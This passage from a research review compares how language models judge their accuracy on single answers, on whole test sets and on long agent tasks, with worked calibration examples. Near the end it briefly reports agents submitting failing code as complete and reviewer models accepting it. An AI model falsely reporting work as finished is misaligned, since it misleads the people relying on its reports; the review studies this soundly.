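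Claude 3 probably reversed the effect. Its mean confidence in single answers on high-school physics was at most 89.6%, by the same calculation as before. It got 43% of the answers right, and its estimate after answering of how many were right was off by 56 points. That estimate would be 98.7% if the model never underestimated a set, and with so large an error it can hardly have underestimated often. The same reasoning gives reversals of at least six points on college physics and five on expert physics.

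GPT-4o did not show a stable effect either. On high-school biology, its mean item confidence was at most 97.7%, while its count after answering was 99.7%, a small reversal. Xu and colleagues also tested it on 100 open questions from each of two sets. On the easier set, Natural Questions, mean item confidence was 77.2% and the count was 78%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, the figures were 87% and 78%.

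The students in Gigerenzer and colleagues' experiments had a gap of 16 to 19 points on both easier and harder questions. The gap is less consistent in models, and in GPT-4o it appeared mainly on hard questions. Forgotten lucky guesses also do not easily explain the models' gap, because such guesses should be rarer on questions with four options and rarer still on open ones.

When the model estimates its score without answering the questions, the gap looks much more like the human one, at least on hard questions. The gap was 9 to 29 points on expert physics and 62 points on SimpleQA, where the model estimated that it would get only 25% right. The 25% figure is questionable because it is inconsistent with the accuracy of 36% and the ECE of 6 points that the article gives for the same test. If the accuracy and the ECE are right, the estimate was between 30% and 42%, and the gap was still at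 least 45 points. But estimates made without answering mix the effect of asking about a set with the effect of asking beforehand, so they should not count as evidence for the human effect.

Even the comparison after answering is imperfect, because Xu and colleagues collected item confidences and counts in separate prompts, and the model's answers could differ slightly between the two. In the human studies, each person rated their answers and then estimated their total in one sitting. Cash and colleagues' sessions are better designed, and the averages in their supplement could provide a firmer test.

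### What newer models add

The models in both studies date from 2023 to early 2025. No study seems to have directly compared the two judgments in a model from 2026. Several newer studies do report models' confidence in single answers, and their results show where asking about the whole set would be informative.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models for a confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer to research questions. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of at least 90. Its mean confidence in them was 98.5%, which implies about 121 right answers, but only 102 (82.9%) were right. If the model's global estimate were 15 points below its mean confidence, as in humans, it would estimate about 103 right answers, which is close to the true count. If there were no gap, its global estimate would be as wrong as its confidences. Asking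 the model for a global estimate at the end of the session would distinguish these cases.

Some other recent models have item confidences much closer to their accuracy. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 76% of its answers right with an ECE of 6.9 points, so its mean item confidence was between 69% and 83%. If its estimate of its total were 15 points below that mean, it would underestimate its total by at least eight points, as the students in Konstanz did on the city questions. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was much less well calibrated, with 55% right and an ECE of 34.4 points, so newer models are not always better calibrated.

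Some models give nearly the same confidence to every answer, so there is almost no distinction between their item and global judgments. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing an author's age and found that confidence was a far better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 with a standard deviation of 5.2, and Claude Fable 5's averaged 67.7 with a standard deviation of 7.0. Fable 5's confidence had a weak positive correlation with being right (0.12), while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

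Newer models that answer more accurately are also not necessarily better at discrimination, meaning telling their right answers from their wrong ones. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) ranked 20 models on accuracy and on discrimination, and the two rankings were roughly opposite. GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for discrimination, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked 13th for accuracy and second for discrimination.

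## What a model's self-assessment is based on

A model's confidence can match its accuracy without being based on information about that model. It could come from a habit, for example of replying "90%" to most questions, or from a sense of how hard a question is for language models in general. It could also come from information about the model's own ability, for example that it is good at chemistry and bad at dates. The table shows what each source would produce on its own.

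| Source | Confidence in single answers | Global estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Habitual level | Nearly the same for every answer | Nearly the same share for every set, easy or hard |
| General difficulty | Lower on questions that most models get wrong | Lower on harder sets, but equal for strong and weak models |
| Own ability | Lower on questions that this model gets wrong, even if others get them right | Close to this model's accuracy on each set |

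The last two are hard to tell apart. Suppose two models answer the same ten questions. Both get four right, both get two wrong, and they split the other four, with each model getting right the two that the other gets wrong. Confidences based only on general difficulty could be 1 for the four questions both get right, 0.5 for the four they split, and 0 for the two both get wrong. For either model, these confidences add up to six, the number of questions it gets right, and the AUROC is 22/24, or 0.92. Global and item-level self-assessment both look excellent, although the two models' confidences are identical. Only the four split questions could reveal self-knowledge, because a model that knew its own abilities would be more confident on the two it gets right.

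Researchers who want to measure a model's sense of general difficulty should not count that model's own results toward the difficulty of a question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) avoids this by calculating each problem's difficulty from the other models' answers.

### A habitual level of confidence

Much of the confidence that models state is habitual. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang, 2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions from 12 datasets. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, average confidence ranged from 62.4 to 88.3 across models and conditions, but the confidence of DeepSeek V4 and of Claude Fable 5 varied little from one answer to the next.

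A model's confidences in the four mutually exclusive options of a multiple-choice question should average 25%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports averages of 50% to 79% when each option appeared as the model's own answer. When the same options appeared as the user's answers, confidence was 16 to 27 points lower on average, depending on how the researchers asked. The questions and options were the same in both cases, so evidence about which option was right cannot explain the difference.

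The same study suggests that part of this habit comes from the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. The researchers compared six models before and after this training, measuring confidence as the probability a model assigned to the word "true". Calibration error increased in all six, with the largest rise in Gemma 3 4B, from 0.02 to 0.65.

Global estimates also depend on things other than ability, such as the role a model is asked to play. But a habit of reporting the same confidence every time cannot fully explain self-assessment, because several chatbots in Cash and colleagues' study gave confidence judgments that distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones.

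### One scale of difficulty for 20 models

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for the source of the remaining information by comparing 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on six benchmarks. Three mainly test knowledge (SQuAD, MMLU-Pro and LegalBench), two test mathematics (MATH and Omni-MATH), and one tests scientific programming (SciCode). Before attempting a question, each model had to reply yes or no when asked if it could answer it. SQuAD is normally a reading test, but the researchers removed the passages, so the models had to judge whether they could answer without them.

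Yes-or-no replies are awkward to compare. Suppose that two models put the questions in exactly the same order of difficulty, but one says yes to the easiest 80% and the other to the easiest 30%. They disagree on half of the questions, and the ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.33. However, all the disagreements go the same way, with the first model saying yes and the second saying no. Moran and Whiting's method makes use of this pattern:

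1. They assumed that a continuous degree of confidence lies behind every reply, and that each model says yes when this confidence is above its own cut-off.
2. For each pair of models, they estimated the correlation between these hidden degrees of confidence, which statisticians call a tetrachoric correlation. For the two models in the example it is 1.
3. They used factor analysis to find out how many separate scales are needed to explain the correlations among all the models. If one scale explains most of them, the models order the questions in much the same way and differ mainly in their cut-offs.
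4. They repeated the analysis 100 times after shuffling each model's replies, to see how strong a scale could appear by chance.

On SQuAD, one scale explained about 55% of the variation in confidence, and the next explained far less. MMLU-Pro also had one scale well above chance, while LegalBench had two. Models that said yes more often on one benchmark tended to do so on others (typical correlation about 0.5), which suggests that the cut-offs were partly habitual. On factual questions, a model's reply therefore seems to combine general difficulty, which sets the order of the questions, with habit, which sets the cut-off.

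A shared confidence scale would not be a problem if the models also failed on the same questions. To a large extent they did, as one scale explained about 68% of the variation in right and wrong answers on SQuAD. But the confidence scale and the performance scale did not match well. Their correlation across questions was 0.59, and it fell to 0.23 after the researchers excluded questions on which more than 90% or fewer than 10% of the models said yes, or got the answer right. Some of this fall is expected, because removing extreme cases lowers almost any correlation.

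Their other test takes questions that one model says it can answer and another says it cannot, as in the earlier example, and checks whether the first model does better. It uses Kendall's tau, which is 0 if there is no relation and 1 if the more confident model always does better. The average was 0.037 on SQuAD and 0.025 on Omni-MATH. Even these small values came from pairs of models with different overall accuracy. A strong model that usually says yes will tend to beat a weak one that usually says no, even if neither model's prediction depends on the particular question. Among pairs with similar accuracy, the relation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

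Yes-or-no replies may hide differences in confidence, since a model that is 95% sure of one answer and 60% sure of another can say yes to both. Moran and Whiting therefore asked a few of the models the same questions 20 times, with some randomness, and used the share of yes replies as the model's confidence. In six of seven comparisons, the average of all the models' single replies predicted a model's correctness better than that model's own 20 replies did, and in the seventh the two did equally well. On SQuAD, for example, the AUROC for Claude 3 Haiku's answers was 0.62 with its own replies and 0.75 with the average of all models. The average has an advantage because combining many models cancels out their individual errors. A stricter test would be to check whether adding Haiku's own replies to that average improves the prediction.

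### Why mathematics looks like an exception

On MATH, the more confident model did slightly better, even among pairs with equal accuracy. Moran and Whiting then divided the models into those trained to reason at length and the rest. The relation was clear only in pairs with one model of each kind, where the median tau was 0.129. The reasoning models had often solved the problem while considering whether they could, so their estimates were retrospective, although the question was meant to produce prospective ones.

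Moran and Whiting define self-knowledge as judging an ability without using it, so they do not count a self-assessment that requires solving the problem. Someone who relies on the self-assessment may not care about this distinction, but a self-assessment made this way can take about as much computation as an answer.

Pairs of reasoning models showed no significant relation, which is harder to explain. Moran and Whiting consider this natural if both models are calculating, but attempting a problem should give each model some information about its own chances, so the more confident one should still do better. There may be too few problems that only one of two strong models can solve.

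### Predicting one's own errors and another model's

Another way to test for self-knowledge is to compare a model's predictions of its own results with a different model's predictions of them. A model with private information about its own ability should predict its results better than another equally capable model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on records of which MMLU questions each had answered correctly. Each model then predicted both its own results and the other's.

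When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen predicted both its own results and Llama's better than Llama did. The researchers attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects, which helps it recognize wrong answers. When the predictor saw only the question, the two did about equally well. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen after the same training.

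Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a rule that always predicts success would be right about as often as either model. The models' equal scores therefore do not show whether either could identify the questions that Llama would get wrong.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on its own record and another on the records of eight models, including Qwen3-8B. The second copy predicted Qwen3-8B's results better, with an AUROC of 0.867 compared with 0.835, although it had more training examples. It also predicted the results of Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, better than a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record (0.876 compared with 0.853).

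Most of what these predictors learned therefore applies to models in general. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) found a similar pattern in the stated confidence of 33 models on MMLU. Confidence separated right from wrong answers best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. This pattern held for the models as a group, but the profiles of individual models were too unreliable to interpret.

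Some information about a particular model helps predict whether its answers are right, but that information can come from outside the model. Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor that saw the question and the chosen option. Its accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.3% when they removed the answering model's name from the training material. They also gave Qwen3-32B five similar past questions, with Gemma 3 27B's answers and whether they were right. Qwen3-32B's AUROC for predicting Gemma's results rose from 0.725 to 0.796, although the smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit. People may use their memory of earlier tests to estimate a total score. Language models usually lack such memory, but a researcher can supply a record of past results.

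One result suggests that a model's confidence reflects more than a question's general difficulty. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) analyzes 11,000 trials with SimpleQA questions, in which the instructions gave the model a confidence threshold. An analysis using only the threshold scored 0.105 on a measure of how well it explained the model's behavior. Adding the model's confidence raised the score to 0.241, while adding question difficulty instead raised it only to 0.141. Adding both gave 0.242, so difficulty explained almost nothing beyond what confidence already explained. This is evidence about what influences the model's choices, not about whether its confidence is accurate.

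### Comparing two questions

A model without private knowledge of its ability can still have useful information about single answers, and its stated confidence may not convey all of that information. Comparing two answers avoids one source of error, uniform inflation, because adding 20 points to both confidences does not change which is higher.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested this on five models and 14 multiple-choice datasets. The model first answered all the questions. It then saw pairs of questions with its own answers and chose the one it was more confident of having answered correctly. The researchers turned these choices into a score for each question, using methods that rank chess players from the results of their games. In one of them, the Bradley-Terry model, questions i and j have scores sᵢ and sⱼ, and the probability that the model prefers question i is

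P(i preferred to j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

The researchers looked for the scores that best fit all the choices. To evaluate these scores, they ranked the answers by confidence, calculated accuracy on the top share of the ranking for every possible share, and averaged the results. A random ranking would give the model's overall accuracy. Switching from asking for a number to using comparisons raised this average from 76.2% to 82.3% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 84.0% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. Over all five models, the gain was 3.5 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained only 1.1 points, and comparisons did no better for it than asking for a number many times.

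GPT-4o also compared questions without seeing its answers, choosing which one was harder for it. This scored 81.9%, only 2.1 points below the confidence it ordinarily stated when it could see the answers. Much of the information therefore comes from the question itself, as it would if the model relied on how difficult questions are in general.

Comparisons have the disadvantage of producing only a ranking. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the lowest was 0 and the highest was 1, whether the model had got most of the questions right or wrong. The sum of these scores therefore doesn't indicate how many questions the model got right.

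### Training a model to report its confidence

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, tested whether a model that learns to rate single answers also gets better at comparing them. They asked GPT-4.1-mini each training question several times and measured how often its answers agreed. In one kind of training, the model's target confidence was the accuracy usually found at that level of agreement. In the other, the model learned to choose the question it had answered more consistently.

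The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini on three datasets not used in training, covering common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MetaMedQA) and law (LegalBench). The figures for ratings are the usual AUROC, and those for comparisons are the chance that the model chose the question with the more consistent answers.

| Task and test set | Before training | Trained on ratings | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
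|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, TruthfulQA | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Ratings, MetaMedQA | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Ratings, LegalBench | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Comparisons, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons, MetaMedQA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Comparisons, LegalBench | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

Training on either ratings or comparisons improved that task but did not reliably improve the other. The one exception was on MetaMedQA, where training on ratings made the model better at choosing the question it had answered correctly, but not the one it had answered more consistently. Training on both tasks gave the best results for GPT-4.1-mini, but for Llama 3.1 70B it improved only the ratings.

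Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines. The results would also fit a single internal signal if training changes only how the model reports it in each format. Accuracy hardly changed, so the gains did not come from better answers.

Discrimination carried over to new subjects more reliably than calibration did. After training on ratings, calibration error fell on the medical and legal sets but rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

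The training targets came from the model's own answers, so the model may have learned something about itself. It may instead have learned which questions are hard for every model, since those also tend to produce inconsistent answers. To find out which it learned, researchers would have to train another model on the same targets and see whether it predicts them equally well.

### Effort and ability

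Models also produce useful information about their accuracy that their confidence does not reflect. Moran and Whiting trained a simple statistical classifier on features of the question and of the text a model wrote before its yes-or-no reply, such as the text's length and the number of words like "maybe" and "wait". On LegalBench, the classifier predicted Gemini Flash's results with an AUROC of 0.79, while the model's own replies reached only 0.47. The classifier had the advantage of learning from checked answers.

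A simpler approach is to ask about something other than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 38 tasks, from coding to recognizing emotions. After each response, the model gave ratings from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including its confidence, the effort required and its ability to do the task. Effort or ability usually predicted errors better than confidence did. On average, the best scale for each model beat confidence by 6.7 to 10.1 AUROC points, depending on task difficulty and whether the models were proprietary or open. Because the researchers picked the best of seven scales using the same data, the advantage on new data may be smaller.

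Effort ratings were usually the best guide on reasoning tasks, while confidence and ability ratings did better on factual recall tasks. Effort ratings were also the least overoptimistic of the three.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence that these effort ratings contain information about the model itself. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, so the ratings do not depend only on the task. However, larger models could also have a habit of giving lower ratings. Stronger evidence is that the ratings still predicted errors after the researchers accounted for response length and outside ratings of difficulty. But the model could see its own response when it rated its effort, and another model reading that response might have given equally useful ratings.

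These AUROC figures also combine two skills, separating hard tasks from easy ones and separating right answers from wrong ones within a task. Because the researchers pooled answers from many tasks, a scale can score well by giving worse ratings to everything in a hard task, even if its ratings don't separate right from wrong answers within that task. Effort was still most often the best scale within single subject areas, though each area contained several tasks.

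### Ranking answers and ranking tasks

A model can be good at ranking its answers within each task and bad at ranking the tasks. Suppose it gets 80% right on task A, with a confidence of 0.70 in its right answers and 0.50 in its wrong ones. On task B it gets 60% right, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.85. The AUROC is 1 on both tasks, but mean item confidence is 0.66 on A and 0.91 on B, which ranks the tasks in the wrong order. If the model instead gave a confidence of 0.80 to every answer on A and 0.60 to every answer on B, it would rank the tasks correctly but have an AUROC of 0.5 on each.

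Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, measured both skills in three small models on seven multiple-choice tasks. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the options and compared the average for each task with measured accuracy. These averages are mean item confidences, since they didn't ask the models for a global estimate. They also estimated accuracy on each task from a few questions with known answers and checked the estimate on the remaining questions.

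| Measure | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for single answers | 0.681 | 0.756 | 0.787 |
| ECE for single answers | 0.331 | 0.238 | 0.069 |
| Brier score | 0.332 | 0.239 | 0.139 |
| Rank correlation of mean confidence and accuracy across tasks | 0.679 | 0.607 | 0.857 |
| Average error of mean confidence | 0.328 | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| Average error with 1 labeled example | 0.399 | 0.343 | 0.263 |
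| Average error with 4 labeled examples | 0.176 | 0.163 | 0.137 |
| Average error with 16 labeled examples | 0.089 | 0.079 | 0.071 |
| Average error with 64 labeled examples | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.037 |

Better confidence in single answers need not bring a better ranking of tasks. Qwen3-4B does better than Qwen3-1.7B on all three measures for single answers but worse at ranking the tasks. The difference in ranking is small. With only seven tasks, swapping two neighboring tasks in the order of confidence could lower the correlation from 0.679 to 0.607. The result does not show that larger models are worse at ranking tasks, and the newer Qwen3.5-4B did best on every measure of confidence.

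In all three models, the ECE is only slightly larger than the average error of mean confidence. Most of the calibration error therefore seems to come from confidence being too high or too low overall on each task, which a few labeled examples can reveal. For both Qwen3 models, four examples gave a better estimate of accuracy than the model's mean confidence over the whole task. For Qwen3.5-4B, mean confidence had an average error of 0.059, which was lower than the error with 16 examples but not with 64.

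## Forecasts of success on long tasks

An agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or searching the web, and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. A long task is a single item in an agent's workload, so the agent's estimate of its chance of finishing is an item-level judgment. It is also a global judgment in the sense that it covers all the steps in the task. The agent succeeds only if it gets every necessary step right, so 49 correct steps out of 50 is a failure, even though 49 correct answers out of 50 on a test would score 98%.

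### What the steps imply about the task

Suppose that a task has 50 steps, all of them necessary, and that each succeeds with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The expected number of successful steps is 49, but the probability that the whole task succeeds is

P(success) = 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a task has 50 independent steps that must all succeed, an agent with a 98% chance of success on each step has a 36% chance of completing the task. An agent that gave 98% as its forecast for the whole task would be overconfident by 62 percentage points, even if its confidence in each step was perfectly calibrated. Small errors in step confidence also change the task forecast substantially, since 99% per step gives 61% for the task and 97% gives 22%.

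Retries help if the agent detects its failures. If it detects every failed step and retries once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996 and the task with probability 0.98. If it detects only half of its failures, each step succeeds with probability 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.9898 and the task with probability 0.60.

Correlated errors can also raise the figure. Suppose the steps never fail on 80% of 50-step tasks, and each step succeeds with probability 0.90 on the rest. An average step still succeeds 98% of the time, but about 80% of tasks succeed because the failures are concentrated in the other 20%. If all 50 steps always succeeded or failed together, the task would succeed 98% of the time.

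In real coding work, failures compound over long tasks, but agents sometimes recover from them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of open-source projects. Each request started from the code the agent had produced so far. The agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, so if the steps were independent, they would complete all 20 in about 36% of attempts (0.95²⁰). The actual figure was close, with just under 40% of attempts having no failed request or broken earlier test. Another 11% or so recovered from a failure, so 51% ended with working code.

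More chains would recover if the agents noticed their mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents each time a request failed verification and allowed one repair, completion rose from 51% to 59%.

Multiplying per-step success rates predicts task success much less well in *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), whose 69 tasks each consist of 5 to 15 large engineering requests. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps. If its steps were independent, it would complete an eight-step task about 1% of the time, but it completed 18.5% of the tasks. Across all nine models, steps succeeded 70.2% of the time after a passed step and only 14.1% of the time after a failed one. Some tasks are harder than others at every step, and a failure also damages the code that later steps depend on. An agent's average success rate per step is therefore a poor basis for a forecast unless the agent also knows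 what kind of task it faces.

### Forecasts before short coding tasks

Researchers have mostly asked agents to forecast their success on the whole task, without asking about the steps. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut ran three experiments. The first was the test on 1,140 short programming tasks mentioned earlier. Every model's forecasts were too high on average, even though the researchers warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake.

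Most of the models were better than chance at predicting which problems they would solve. Larger and newer models did not generally have a higher AUROC. Among the Claude models, however, each more capable model was less overconfident and tended to have a higher AUROC, though most of them still scored below several Llama and GPT models.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In the second experiment, a model received nine offers in a row, each a contract to solve one Python problem. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. If it declined, its balance stayed the same. Before each decision, it estimated its chance of success, and it could see all its earlier contracts, decisions and results.

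Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Each sequence had nine places, and each place held one of these two kinds of problem, which allows 2⁹ = 512 sequences. Each model worked through all of them, so exactly half of the contracts were solvable. A model would break even by accepting every contract or by declining every one. A model that accepted only the solvable contracts would earn an average of $0.50 per contract.

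Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted most contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and continued to earn roughly nothing. Several other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. These models earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their AUROC, which measures how well they could tell which contracts they could do, rose only slightly or not at all.

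It may seem odd that accepting fewer contracts can raise profits without better discrimination. Since half of the problems are solvable,

expected profit per contract = ½ × (share of solvable problems accepted − share of unsolvable problems accepted)

A model that declined contracts at random would lower both shares equally and still earn nothing. Caution increases earnings only if the model can already tell the two kinds of contract apart, at least partly.

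A hypothetical model always gives a confidence of either 95% or 85%. It gives 95% to 60% of the solvable problems and to 30% of the unsolvable ones, so its AUROC is 0.65. With equal stakes, a contract is worth accepting if the chance of success is above 50%, so the model accepts every contract and earns nothing. Its average confidence is 89.5%, about 40 points too high. Subtracting 40 points from every forecast changes the two values to 55% and 45% but leaves the AUROC at 0.65. The model now accepts 60% of the solvable problems and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and earns $0.15 per contract.

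An overall correction of this kind needs only global information, the model's success rate, which a few results are enough to estimate. The correction lets the model profit from the discrimination it already has. In the example, the model can gain the remaining 35 cents per contract only by knowing more about the individual problems.

The real models did not apply this correction to their stated forecasts. Even after several failures, their average forecast stayed above 50%, and it fell much less than their acceptance rate. Their decisions nevertheless followed the forecasts closely. Barkan and colleagues grouped the decisions by the model's balance at the time and, for each balance, found the forecast cut-off that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. These cut-offs predicted nearly all the decisions.

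The cut-offs were above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion, a reluctance to take fair bets. This interpretation assumes that the stated confidences were accurate, and the experiment does not distinguish risk aversion from a correction for overconfidence. If only half of a model's 80% forecasts have come true, it should accept a contract only when its stated confidence is above 80%, even if it is not averse to risk. The instructions encouraged this adjustment by telling the model that failing a contract it had accepted was a sign of overconfidence.

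The test is also easier than ordinary work because each problem was one that either all the models could solve or none could. A model needed only a general sense of difficulty to get the maximum score.

### Forecasts during a task

For the third experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported bug in a real software project. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls and had to forecast its success after each one. It gave one more estimate after submitting its work.

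Although the researchers expected the forecasts to improve as the agents learned more about the task, only GPT-4o among the ten models became substantially less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The final estimates had a significantly higher AUROC than the first forecasts in only four models, all made by OpenAI. In the Sonnet models, discrimination rose early in the task and then fell below its starting level. These models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, while their confidence on the other tasks rose more slowly but gradually caught up. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the rest.

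In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a second agent, built on the same model as the first, estimate the first agent's chance of success on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Before the work, the second agent could read the project's files but not run any code. During the work, it saw the first agent's progress after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change. The table gives its average estimate in percent, with the AUROC in brackets.

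| Time of the estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70 (0.62) | 99 (0.53) | 64 (0.64) |
| After 25% of the steps | 67 (0.53) | 87 (0.49) | 58 (0.62) |
| After 50% | 63 (0.51) | 80 (0.64) | 37 (0.52) |
| After 75% | 47 (0.53) | 67 (0.64) | 17 (0.52) |
| After the work | 73 (0.58) | 77 (0.51) | 61 (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61 (0.55) | 62 (0.57) | 47 (0.64) |
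| Actual success rate | 35 | 22 | 27 |

Gemini made the largest error when estimating its success after attempting the tasks. It estimated 77%, but its actual success rate was 22%. Its forecasts before the tasks were even worse, averaging 99%, so they could hardly distinguish one task from another.

All three models became less confident as they worked, but their lower confidence did little to indicate which tasks would fail. Claude's overconfidence fell from 37 points before the start to ten points halfway through. Over the same period, its AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.52, so its forecasts were barely better than chance at separating successes from failures. Over the course of the work, its confidence dropped slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed.

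In all three models, the forecast before the work distinguished success from failure slightly better than the ordinary review afterwards. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. With only 100 tasks, the evidence for a difference is weak. The 95% confidence interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

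*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found the opposite for questions that require long web searches or expert knowledge. It tested five open-weight models as agents that reported their confidence with every action. The AUROC at the last step averaged 0.85 over all the models and benchmarks. It was no higher than 0.60 at the halfway point and still below 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through.

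Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to changes of approach. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, 87% of the searches contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average number of changes was 8.5. Halfway through a search, an agent's confidence often concerns an approach it will soon abandon. By the final step, the agent has an answer and can compare it with all the clues in the question. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the search, confidence at the end was 15 points higher when the answer was right and six points lower when it was wrong.

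On command-line tasks, where early actions change the files that later ones depend on, agents changed direction less often. Midway forecasts were also more informative there, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for Li and colleagues' three models. Kaddour and colleagues' finding that doubt was uninformative therefore does not hold for all agents. Li and colleagues also asked the working agent for the estimate, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a second agent.

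The agents' final confidence distinguished successes from failures well but was poorly calibrated. In the longer searches, average confidence was 77% at the halfway point and 65% at the end, but only 31% of searches succeeded. Final confidence was still useful for deciding when to restart. With a similar number of steps, agents that restarted when it was low got more answers right than agents that stopped to rethink whenever their confidence dropped midway.

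### Asking the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also changed the instructions for the review after the work. They asked the second agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate, instead of asking whether the change was correct. The new instructions lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and reduced calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. They also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

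In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line change to a library catalog an 85% chance of success. The reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the new field out of the results, and the change failed.

That example suggests better discrimination, but lowering all the estimates would also have reduced calibration error, because the ordinary ones were far too high. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much the estimates fell on successful and failed tasks. For GPT, they fell by 11 points on successes and 12 on failures, so the new instructions had about the same effect as subtracting a constant. For Gemini, they fell by 5 points on successes and 18 on failures, and for Claude by 8 and 16. These larger drops on failures would mean better discrimination, but neither difference is statistically significant.

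Cuadron and Gupta found a similar division among newer models. They asked ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, to accept or reject finished code. Half of the code was correct, and the other half had been submitted as complete by an agent but failed the hidden tests. The models were right 53% of the time. Seven lenient models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code, and three strict ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code, so making a reviewer stricter mostly replaced one kind of error with the other.

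### Small and frontier models on terminal tasks

In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) compared two models small enough to run on a personal device with the much larger GLM-5.2. The tasks required work in a terminal, such as configuring a server or repairing a program. Each model read the instructions and estimated its probability of success five times before acting, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They calculated the actual success rate from repeated attempts, up to 32 per task. The forecasts in the table are approximate because each is the sum of the published success rate and the published overconfidence.

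| Model and benchmark | Actual success (%) | Average forecast (%) | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 73 | 86 | 13 |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62 | 77 | 15 |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55 | 77 | 22 |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32 | 56 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42 | 80 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22 | 63 | 41 |

Every model's overconfidence was two to three points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder benchmark, which is a small hard-easy effect. From TBLite to Terminal-Bench, Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points and its average forecast by about 22. Subtracting its overconfidence on TBLite, 22 points, from its Terminal-Bench forecasts would leave an average error of only two points. This kind of correction worked much less well across the question sets in Michael and colleagues' study, where overconfidence varied far more with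 difficulty.

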